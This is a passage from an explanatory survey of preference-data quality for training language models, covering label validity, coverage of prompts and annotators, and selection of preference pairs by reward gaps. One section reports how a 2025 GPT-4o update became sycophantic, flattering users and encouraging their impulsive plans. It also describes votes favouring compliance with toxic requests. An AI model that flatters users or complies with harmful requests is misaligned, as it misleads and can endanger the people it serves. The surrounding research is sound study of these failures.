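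On Arena, high values of the refusal feature mostly marked pairs in which one response rightly refused a toxic request and the voter chose the other, which often complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its scores on other abilities, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

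This is a large effect for so few labels, and much better than the mixed results Yeh and Li got from reversing labels that a reward model disagreed with. But the model still got more than half the safety questions wrong, and the experiment did not train a policy. Reversing the same 1,000 votes also changed Arena's ranking, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points and moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

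### Summarising preferences as written principles

Inverse Constitutional AI is an alternative that uses language models at every step. A model reads preference pairs, proposes principles that could explain the choices, and merges similar ones into a short list, or "constitution". Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from this method and their own on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their method, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which did not find the preference for unsafe answers on Arena. The Inverse Constitutional AI principles were broader, such as answering the question directly, and some added information to Movva and colleagues' features.

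A list of principles does not determine which response is preferred. Suppose one response is more detailed and friendlier, and the other is more accurate. Counting the principles each response satisfies favours the first, while a judge who puts accuracy first picks the second. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested this on three datasets with six language models. A model that read the whole list chose the same response as a simple majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time. The model reproduced 64.5% of the human labels and the vote 60.7%, but some of the model's advantage may come from its own preferences rather than the list. Rewriting weak principles raised agreement between the model and the vote to 78% and nearly closed the gap in how well they reproduced the human labels.

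The wording of a principle is also open to interpretation. When two different models both judged a principle applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model's repeated judgments agreed 80.5% of the time.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) starts from people's stated reasons and values instead, and scores a principle by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant pairs} + \alpha}.$$

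The constant $\alpha$ penalizes principles with little evidence. If $\alpha$ is 5, a principle that is right on all four relevant pairs scores 0.44, and one that is right on 80 out of 100 scores 0.76. A high score still isn't evidence of validity. If annotators reward padding, "prefer the longer response" will score well. Because the principle is written down, a developer can read it and object.

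### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

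OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' approval and completed the launch on 25 April. It began restoring the old version three days later and has since called the launch the wrong decision.

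A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply at that moment. OpenAI wanted more than this, and its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Its definition of quality was sound, but the thumbs-up measured approval instead. The trial with users could not reveal the problem because it also measured approval. The experts' impression was only a check of face validity, usually the weakest kind of validity check, but the experts were judging the model against the guidelines.

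In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, OpenAI also announced tests for sycophancy before each launch and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour even when the numbers look good.

### Whether objectivity covers this

Wang and Strong's list includes objectivity, which means that data are unbiased and impartial. The Data Management Wiki defines it by how a value is produced, and gives readings from a calibrated instrument as an example. Objectivity covers the bias of an annotator who knows which company's model wrote each response and favours that company, but not an impartial annotator's liking for long answers. An objective label can still be a poor measure of the quality intended, just as a calibrated stopwatch can be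 a poor measure of how well a child reads.

The other classical dimensions do not test whether a label measures the intended quality either. A sincere vote for a flattering answer is correct by Wand and Wang's definition, because it records what the annotator thought. The five inherent characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012 include neither objectivity nor validity. Fitness for use would rule out labels that reward the wrong quality, but it provides no test for finding them. A quality model for preference data therefore needs validity as a separate dimension.

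### Whether people want what they choose

People may choose long, neatly formatted or agreeable answers because they like them. If so, researchers who call these choices errors are replacing people's values with their own.

For formatting, the objection is largely right. Annotators in Community Alignment differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs to lists. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs, and neither group is mistaken. Correcting for format can also make a reward model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. Averaged over the five features, the share of pairs on which the models conflicted with human judgement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had previously favoured lists about as much as people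 did.

The controlled rewrites test whether people want padding and vagueness themselves, without relying on the researchers' values. If people choose long answers but don't choose the same content at greater length, they want what usually comes with length. A reward model that learns to score length itself highly then misrepresents their preferences.

Flattery is a harder case, because some people do seem to reward it. Prolific responds by distinguishing preference (what people pick) from taste (the ability to recognise what is good). But it uses a language model's scores to determine which answers were good, so this only moves the value judgement from people to the model. It would be better to ask the same people again once they know whether the answer was true, or have acted on it, because a vote they would take back is a poor measure of quality even by their own standard.

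Arena's votes against refusals may well pass such a test, since the voters got what they asked for. Reversing those votes means overruling the voters on the grounds that a model's answers can harm people who had no vote, which is openly a value judgement. Wallach and colleagues recommend separating the debate over what to measure, in which users, policymakers and affected groups can take part, from the technical question of whether an instrument measures it. Arena's labels are valid if the target is whatever voters pick, though they will help to train an unsafe model, and invalid if the target is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. A developer therefore has to choose the target before anyone can count the errors.

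## Completeness and amount of data

A dataset can have valid labels and still leave out much of what the trained model will face. The classical completeness check, which counts empty fields, cannot find such gaps. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label, 200 empty fields give a completeness of 1 − 200/40,000 = 0.995. Training needs these four fields, so almost any usable dataset scores close to 1 on them. If none of the 10,000 prompts comes from someone in a medical emergency, the score stays the same, because the check covers only the pairs that were collected.

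The definition in ISO/IEC 25012 goes further and asks whether all expected records are present. This works for a payroll, where the list of employees determines which records to expect. Nobody has such a list for conversations with a language model, so developers have to decide what the data should cover:

- Coverage of prompts and situations is how much of what users will ask, and of the circumstances in which they ask it, appears in the prompts.
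- Coverage of responses is how much of the range of possible answers to a prompt appears among the responses that annotators compare.
- Coverage of people is how well the annotators represent those whom the model will serve.

One cannot make up for another. Annotators from fifty countries cannot express a preference for a frank answer if both responses are evasive.

### Good responses that nobody compared

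In 2025, Pan and colleagues proved a theorem about DPO and missing responses. Let $y_h$ be a good response to the prompt $x$ that never appears in a pair. Then a step of training leaves its probability unchanged:

$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x).$$

If the response appears, its probability rises when it wins more often than the policy currently predicts and falls when it wins less often.

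Suppose a user asks about a lump under the skin, and the policy can give three answers. The data contain comparisons of only the first two, and annotators usually prefer the one that lists causes.

| Policy | Vague reassurance | List of causes | Causes, and when to see a doctor | Odds of the list over reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| B | 1% | 8% | 91% | 8 to 1 |

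For a given reference model, the DPO loss depends only on the odds between the two responses in each pair, so both policies have the same loss. Policy B is much better, but no label gives it a lower loss. The loss would also be the same if the third answer were dangerous.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that this second possibility is a real weakness of DPO. A policy can fit the pairs well and still give responses that the reference model would never give. RLHF limits this drift because it applies its penalty to the policy's own new responses. With bounded rewards, it needs data that cover only policies fairly close to the reference model, whereas DPO needs data that cover every possible policy. Their measure of coverage is the largest ratio

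$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the collected responses come. If a response makes up 1% of the collected responses but the trained policy gives it 20% of the time, $C$ is at least 20. An error in that response's reward then matters 20 times as much in use as it did in training.

Song and colleagues also added a penalty to DPO that uses unlabelled responses from the policy. In a 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the drift. The result fits the theory, but they did not vary the coverage of the data.

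Pan and colleagues prove their theorem for an idealised case in which training can adjust the probability of each response separately, and they drop terms that are tiny when the training steps are small. In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so a change to one affects the others. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, A, B and C, described by two features, with B halfway between A and C. If each starts with a probability of one third, and training on data that favour B over C makes B twice as likely as C, then A also becomes twice as likely as B. The probabilities are now 57% for A, 29% for B and 14% for C. Training therefore raises only the probability of A, which was never in the data, and makes B less likely even though annotators chose it.

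This is good if A is the best answer. But if B won because it was slightly longer than C, A may be a padded answer that nobody would choose. In practice, DPO can train a model to give a good response that is missing from the data, but whether it does depends on how the model generalises, and no annotator has checked the result.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the range of responses matters. They used language models to generate responses to everyday prompts and selected ones that expressed different values. The 15,000 people they surveyed in five countries varied widely in which responses they preferred. The 21 language models they tested varied much less, and in English their answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy. When a model produced four responses by ordinary random sampling, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, and at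 least one emphasised economic and physical security 30% of the time. Asking one model for four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

They then trained policies on PRISM's prompts with different sets of responses, and a GPT-4o judge picked the response that better fitted a given value. With ordinary samples, the trained policies beat the original model only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 models. With the diverse sets from a single model, they won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. The prompts and the judge were the same, so the improvement came from the responses. However, the same judge scored the results, and the experiment tested whether a policy could learn particular values, not whether it became more honest or safer.

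### How much more data helps

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on growing portions of four datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 examples each. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose most per doubling for SafeRLHF, by 2.4 to 4.7% on average, and larger models gained less than small ones. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of 1.1% per doubling for a dataset of summaries. At that rate, going from 10,000 to 160,000 pairs multiplies the labelling cost by 16 and adds about 4.4 points of accuracy.

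On RewardBench, which none of the datasets was built to match, more data usually made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. For safety, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues conclude that a dataset's composition may matter more than its size. I think that is right, but the safety comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covering more situations, because HH-RLHF also contains pairs about harmful requests and its labels may be noisier. Shen and colleagues trained only reward models, so their results don't show how much data a policy needs.

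Shen and colleagues also plotted how quickly each dataset approached its best accuracy. HH-RLHF passed 95% of its best accuracy with 10 to 25% of its pairs, while SafeRLHF needed at least half. This threshold is lenient, since guessing already gets half the pairs right. The curve is still useful, because if it flattens early, more pairs of the same sort will add little. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset report how much better the full dataset performs than 10 to 25% of it.

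### How datasets sample people

For HH-RLHF, 115 annotators supplied 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each, so a few people's tastes can strongly affect any model trained on the data. Later collections spread the work across more people.

| Dataset | People | Countries | How the researchers chose them | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | Not given | No demographic balancing | About 1,470 (mean) |
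| PRISM | 1,500 | 75, by birth | Census matching in the UK and US, quotas elsewhere | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | A subset of 2,215 balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 67 (median) |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20 | 100 survey respondents per country, matched by sex, age and education | About 250 (mean), all synthetic |

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific. In the UK and US, they could match samples of at least 300 people to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to give each region a similar number of people, and balanced each study by gender where possible. All participants spoke English, and the whole sample is still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Community Alignment reduces the language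 problem, as 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English, but it covers far fewer countries.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from an existing survey of values instead of recruiting annotators. The survey has nationally representative samples in 92 countries, and language models turned the answers into about 500,000 preference pairs. If a respondent ranks family above work, for example, the models produce a dilemma in which the chosen response puts family first. Nobody in the survey saw these responses, so each label is a language model's guess at what the respondent would prefer. The pairs also come from only 2,000 people.

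### Whether the choice of people changes the model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. For each of seven base models, they then used DPO to train separate versions on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, but did not differ in emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap was similar between models trained on White participants' ratings and those trained on Black participants'. Neither the political nor the racial comparison showed a difference in toxicity.

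These effects are consistent but small. The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Using every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for using the majority rating. A language model scored all the outputs, so the results also depend on how that model scores toxicity and emotional awareness.

For PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues trained one model per country and compared its answers with the country's profile in a separate study of culture. Training reduced the average error by 16% for Japan and 28% for India, with three other countries in between. About 70% of the time, people in India and Japan judged the trained model's answers more typical of their country's values than the original model's. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance. The comparison used prompts on which the two models differed most, so the difference in everyday use is probably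 smaller. The trained models also differed from each other much less than the countries do, reproducing only about 18% of the variation between countries.

Better coverage of people can conflict with harmlessness. If a survey respondent said that bribery is justifiable, PLURAL contains pairs that favour justifying it.

Neither study compares a narrow sample with a broad one for training a single model. Kirk and colleagues compared such samples, but for choosing among existing models. Small groups were more likely than large ones to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. When 100 White Americans chose instead of a representative sample of 100 Americans, the US sample as a whole was at least as satisfied, but non-White participants were worse off, which an average rating would not have shown.

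### Measuring coverage

For situations, developers can write a list $T$ of what the model should handle and count the pairs $n_t$ for each situation $t$. With a required minimum of $m$ pairs, coverage is

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbf{1}[n_t \ge m].$$

Coverage is the share of listed situations that reach the minimum, so if 41 of 50 do, coverage is 0.82. HelpSteer3 should score close to zero on a list of unsafe requests, because its annotators had to skip them. The measure's usefulness depends on the list, which should draw on real use and past failures as well as situations the developers imagine.

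An average across situations gives a missing one the same weight whether it concerns recipes or suicide, so developers should also report the number of pairs in each rare but serious category. Searching for prompts in these categories or writing them takes much less work than random sampling. If a situation occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including even one.

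Applied to responses, Zhang and colleagues' measure is the share of prompts for which the annotator sees at least one response of each relevant type. For a borderline request, the types might be a refusal, a partial answer and full compliance.

For people, one can compare each group's share of the annotators, $a_g$, with its share of the population served, $p_g$:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |a_g - p_g|.$$

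The distance is 0 if the shares match and 1 if the two have no group in common. The same formula works for shares of labels, which matter more in training because some annotators label far more than others. *PALMs* (2026) gives counts for pairs taken from Community Alignment, in which India supplies 33% and the US, Brazil, France and Italy 16 to 18% each. The distance is 0.13 from equal shares but about 0.35 from shares by population, because India has about two thirds of the five countries' combined population. The distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which population the model is for.

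A sample can match the census on age and gender and still consist of people with unusual opinions. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models could not reproduce people's judgements of texts from demographics alone, and learned mainly from examples of each person's ratings. It would help to also ask annotators a few questions from a national survey and calculate the distance between their answers and the national results.

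### The cost of breadth

If $N$ labels are split equally among $G$ groups, each group gets $N/G$ labels, and its margin of error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{G}$. With 10,000 labels from one group, the estimated share of its members who prefer a given type of answer is accurate to within about 1 percentage point. With the same number split among 20 groups, each group has 500 labels and a margin of about 4.4 points. These margins assume independent labels, so they are too small if a few people supply most of the labels.

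*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers 22 countries with 15,530 training pairs, ranging from 1,219 for Egypt to 417 for Mauritania. Checking the test pairs for cultural accuracy left some countries with even fewer. For Somalia, annotators kept only 32 of 144 test pairs, and a percentage based on 32 pairs can be off by 17 points. Dividing people by several attributes at once shrinks the groups even faster. PLURAL has 100 respondents per country, and splitting them by two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education makes 24 groups that average about four people each.

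Developers also need repeated judgements of the same prompt to tell disagreement from noise, but for a fixed number of judgements, greater breadth leaves fewer repeats. Community Alignment has some of both, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts, while PRISM has one annotator per prompt.

A small pilot can help developers divide the budget. They can give the same prompts to every group and ask some people twice. If two groups' answers differ no more than the same person's answers do from one time to the next, separate quotas for those groups add little information on those prompts. Questions about religion or family may need many groups, while one competent annotator is enough to judge whether a program runs.

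## Quality of the responses and the gap between them

A model can learn very little from a preference pair even when the prompt is relevant and the label is correct. This happens when the responses differ only by a comma, when both are nonsense and the label only identifies the less bad one, or when the policy already strongly favours the chosen response, so training on the pair hardly changes it. Among the classical dimensions, only Wang and Strong's "value-added" comes close to covering this problem, and they defined it as benefit to the user without giving a way to calculate it.

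### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues worked out which policy DPO moves towards. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the share of response $y$ among the chosen responses, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ its share among the rejected ones. If chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

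Suppose the reference model gives three answers equally often:

| Answer | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Ratio | Trained policy, β = 1 | Trained policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 20% | 3 | 71% | 90% |
| Middling | 30% | 30% | 1 | 24% | 10% |
| Bad | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 5% | 0.4% |

Better chosen responses directly raise the ratio for good answers. Replacing bad rejected responses with terrible ones mostly affects answers that people rarely choose, whose ratios are already close to zero. Pan and colleagues therefore expected the quality of the chosen responses to matter more than that of the rejected ones, as long as the two differ enough for DPO to learn anything.

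The formula is better at predicting which way training will move the policy than how far. Developers usually set β between 0.03 and 0.1, and at 0.1 a ratio of 3 becomes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. In practice, training stops long before the policy becomes that extreme.

To test the idea, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then used DPO to train Tülu 3 SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model previously trained only to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The table shows the results on UltraFeedback's prompts, averaged over three runs.

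| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |

Improving the chosen responses from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Worsening the rejected ones from high to worst added only 2.9, even though it changed the average reward score more (5.3 versus 4.0). The difference was smaller for truthfulness, where the two changes added 6.1 and 3.5 points. With prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, each change added only about one point on TruthfulQA.

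Improving the chosen response while keeping the same rejected one also widens the gap between them, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two effects. When they held the gap roughly constant, better chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 if the gap was large and 7.1 if it was small. When they kept the chosen responses and changed only the rejected ones, widening the gap in reward score from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. Per unit of reward score, better chosen responses added 2.3 to 4.0 points and a wider gap added 0.3 to 0.9.

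Improving the quality of the chosen responses helped most in chat. It added only 1.4 to 3.0 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.7 to 2.8 on school mathematics. Some of the chat gain may come from style, since one model selected the best responses, another judged the trained policy, and both may score the same style highly. Pan and colleagues defend their use of a reward model by comparing it with a language-model judge on 10,000 prompts where the two ranked responses differently. Policies trained on the reward model's selection did better. This is evidence that its scores are useful for training, but not that people or experts would agree with them.

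Pan and colleagues also proved that when the rejected responses come from the policy as it trains, and β is small, DPO nearly reduces to imitating the chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, plain imitation scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and this form of DPO scored 37.6. In that setting, comparing chosen and rejected responses adds little to training on the chosen responses alone.

### Learning from two weak responses

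*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that a policy can become much better than its chosen responses. The simplest experiment used a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Imitating responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond both examples. A slight preference for formatting in the labels could have the same effect.

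The method also works for general ability. Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 model as Pan and colleagues, and used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the chosen responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter one to write the rejected responses. Nobody labelled the pairs. Training on them raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data gave 63.0, even though GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in that dataset higher (4.44 out of 5, against 3.98).

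They then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, always labelling the larger model's response as the chosen one. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, and made little difference after that. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse. Both responses in these pairs were probably much better than the trained model's own, and training lowered the probability of both.

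Geng and colleagues explain the gains with a simple classifier. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between a model's parameters and the correct ones, so that a perfect model scores 1. A student with similarity $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the answers of a teacher with similarity $\alpha_c$ over those of a worse teacher with $\alpha_r$. The useful part of the signal is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2).$$

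Teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 give a student at 0.8 a positive signal of 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, even though both are worse than the student. The student improves if this signal outweighs any tendency of the teachers' errors to reinforce its own. With many parameters, the errors of randomly chosen teachers rarely align with the student's. Language models trained on similar text may share more of their errors.

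These results conflict with Pan and colleagues' less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues' averages came mostly from tests of skill, and Pan and colleagues also found smaller effects on such tests. Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may also contain responses worse than the starting model's own, and both studies' findings suggest that improving the chosen responses would help in that range. The two studies measured gaps on different scales, so it is impossible to tell whether Pan and colleagues' small gaps were already past the point where Geng and colleagues' results levelled off.

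Developers can require both a good preferred response and a minimum gap between the two responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent Japanese model, describes sampling four responses per prompt and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. For helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the better response scored above 6 out of 10 and the gap was at least 2.

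### Clear pairs or hard pairs

Developers with a finished dataset can still choose which pairs to train on. Some researchers recommend pairs with a large reward gap because their labels are more reliable, while others recommend pairs with a small gap because the model has more to learn from them.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for clear pairs. If a response wins with probability $p$, many annotators would split accordingly, but a dataset with one label per pair treats the win as certain. They derive the mean squared error that this introduces into the reward model's loss:

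$$\text{MSE} = \big[\text{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p]-1)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The bracket is 0.16 if $p$ is 0.6 for every pair and 0.01 if $p$ is 0.9. But the second factor grows with the reward gap $\Delta$. Lin and colleagues take $p$ from the reward model, which makes the error for a single pair 0 at a gap of 0, 0.07 at a gap of 1 and 0.02 at a gap of 3. The formula therefore gives clear pairs a lower error than moderately clear ones, but not a lower error than near-ties.

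Their experiments are more convincing. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, kept the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a new reward model on those pairs, and used it for RLHF. Compared with using all the data, the best cut-off for each of three policies raised the win rate from 64.8% to 69.9%, from 80.1% to 89.8%, and from 64.3% to 75.0%. The reward models' accuracy hardly changed, though their confidence increased.

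Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the responses' AI ratings and trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with larger differences gave better results. But after DPO on the clearer pairs, training the model to imitate the chosen responses from 7,387 pairs with rating gaps below 0.5 improved it further. A chosen response can be a good example even when comparing it with the rejected one is uninformative.

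The case for training on hard pairs comes from the DPO loss, whose gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The weight is 0.5 at a gap of zero and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measured $\Delta$ with the implicit reward of a separate model already trained with DPO, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. On four datasets, policies trained on these pairs scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than policies trained on a random 10%. They also did as well as policies trained on all the data, or better by up to 2.4 points.

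This selection can remove useful material. A reward model trained on the hardest tenth of one dataset, Skywork, scored 61.4% on reasoning, compared with 83.5% for one trained on all of it. The argument from the loss also has a weakness, because the gap is computed with a different model from the one being trained. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that a policy that starts DPO as a copy of its reference model has a gap of zero on every pair, so all pairs begin with the same weight. Qi and colleagues also rank gaps by their signed value, so they first select the pairs where the selecting model most strongly prefers the rejected response. In HH-RLHF, labels that reward models contradicted this strongly were usually wrong.

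Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine two gaps. The explicit gap, $\Delta_{\text{explicit}}$, is the chosen response's score from a reward model minus the rejected one's. The implicit gap, $\Delta_{\text{implicit}}$, is the same difference in the policy's own reward, as in DPO. They subtract the size of the second from the size of the first:

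$$M_{AP} = |\Delta_{\text{explicit}}| - |\Delta_{\text{implicit}}|.$$

A high score means the responses differ a lot in quality but the policy barely distinguishes them. The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy favoured the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the pair would score 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

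Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with a Llama model and 6.2 with a Gemma model. However, the method requires tuning β to put the two gaps on a common scale. If β is very small, the ranking depends only on the explicit gap, and if it is very large, only on the implicit gap.

### Why the results differ

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues tested explicit and implicit gaps on the same data, and found that selecting pairs with large explicit gaps and selecting pairs with small implicit gaps both beat random selection. The two rules are compatible, since a pair with a large explicit gap can still have a small implicit one if the policy has not yet learned the difference.

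The definition doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because Lin and colleagues also selected pairs with large implicit gaps for DPO and raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%, while Qi and colleagues succeeded with small ones. Lin and colleagues measured the gaps with a model they had already trained on HH-RLHF, the same dataset they were selecting from. After such training, a small gap may mean that a pair contradicts the rest of the dataset, whereas a small gap in a separate model may only mean that the pair is subtle.

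Label noise probably matters too. When GPT-4 relabelled a sample of HH-RLHF, it agreed with the human label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on less than half in the fifth with the smallest. Lin and colleagues also trained reward models on only the pairs with the smallest gaps, and these models did worse than guessing. Three of Qi and colleagues' four main datasets have synthetic labels, which may be more consistent on pairs with small gaps. But they also report competitive results on HH-RLHF, so noise can't be the full explanation.

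A threshold on the gap also changes how much data is left and where it comes from. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 rating points cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and increased the share of chosen responses that came from a stronger teacher model. *ξ-DPO* (2026) gives a further reason not to copy another project's threshold. Its method limits the influence of pairs above a chosen percentile of the gap. Raising the percentile to 99.9 on a dataset with small gaps caused repetitive output, while lowering it to 95 on one with large gaps weakened the model. Developers should compare any selection rule with a random sample of the same size from their own data.

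### Similarity of the two responses

A cheaper check needs no reward model. Shen and colleagues turned each response into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the embeddings of two responses point in the same direction. HH-RLHF has many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, perhaps because its responses come from one family of models. Shen and colleagues classed pairs with a similarity below 0.8 as "high information" and compared reward models trained on them with reward models trained on random samples of the same size. The high-information pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

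Larger models may be better at detecting small differences, and small differences can matter. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are nearly identical as text, but confusing them could kill someone. Conversely, two differently worded answers may be equally good. Similarity is useful for finding near-duplicates, but a developer who removes every similar pair may lose those that train a model to be precise.

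### How much a pair changes the model

The most direct measure of a pair's value would be to train the model with and without it and compare the results. For 5,000 pairs, this would take 5,001 training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer from gradients, which show how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect a loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a simplified form:

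$$\text{IF}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_{\text{val}})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d).$$

Here $\ell(\theta;d)$ is the loss on the pair $d$, and $L(\theta;D_{\text{val}})$ is the average loss over the validation pairs. For example, if a model has two parameters and the validation gradient is (2, 1), a pair with the gradient (1, 1) has an influence of 2 + 1 = 3, so a training step of size 0.01 on it lowers the validation loss by about 0.03. A pair with the gradient (−1, 1) has an influence of −2 + 1 = −1, so the same step raises the loss by about 0.01. The full formula also includes the curvature of the loss, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave out because it takes too much computation.

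Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, divided the pairs into thirds and continued training the models on each third. Low-influence pairs raised the loss on separate test pairs. High-influence pairs lowered it at first, but then the models overfitted. The middle third gave steady improvement. The researchers suggest that validation labels are too subjective to be a perfect guide, so pairs that fit them extremely well are suspect too.

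A pair's influence depends on the model's current parameters, so the same pair can help one model and harm another. The pairs selected for two models overlapped more when the models belonged to the same family. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores improved Llama-3.1-8B on all four benchmarks, but lowered Qwen3-8B's win rate on one of them from 62.1% to 52.2%. An influence score is therefore not a permanent property of a pair that developers can publish with a dataset.

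The exact calculation took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with one billion parameters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues replace it with two quantities that took five minutes. One is the model's implicit reward gap. The other is the difference

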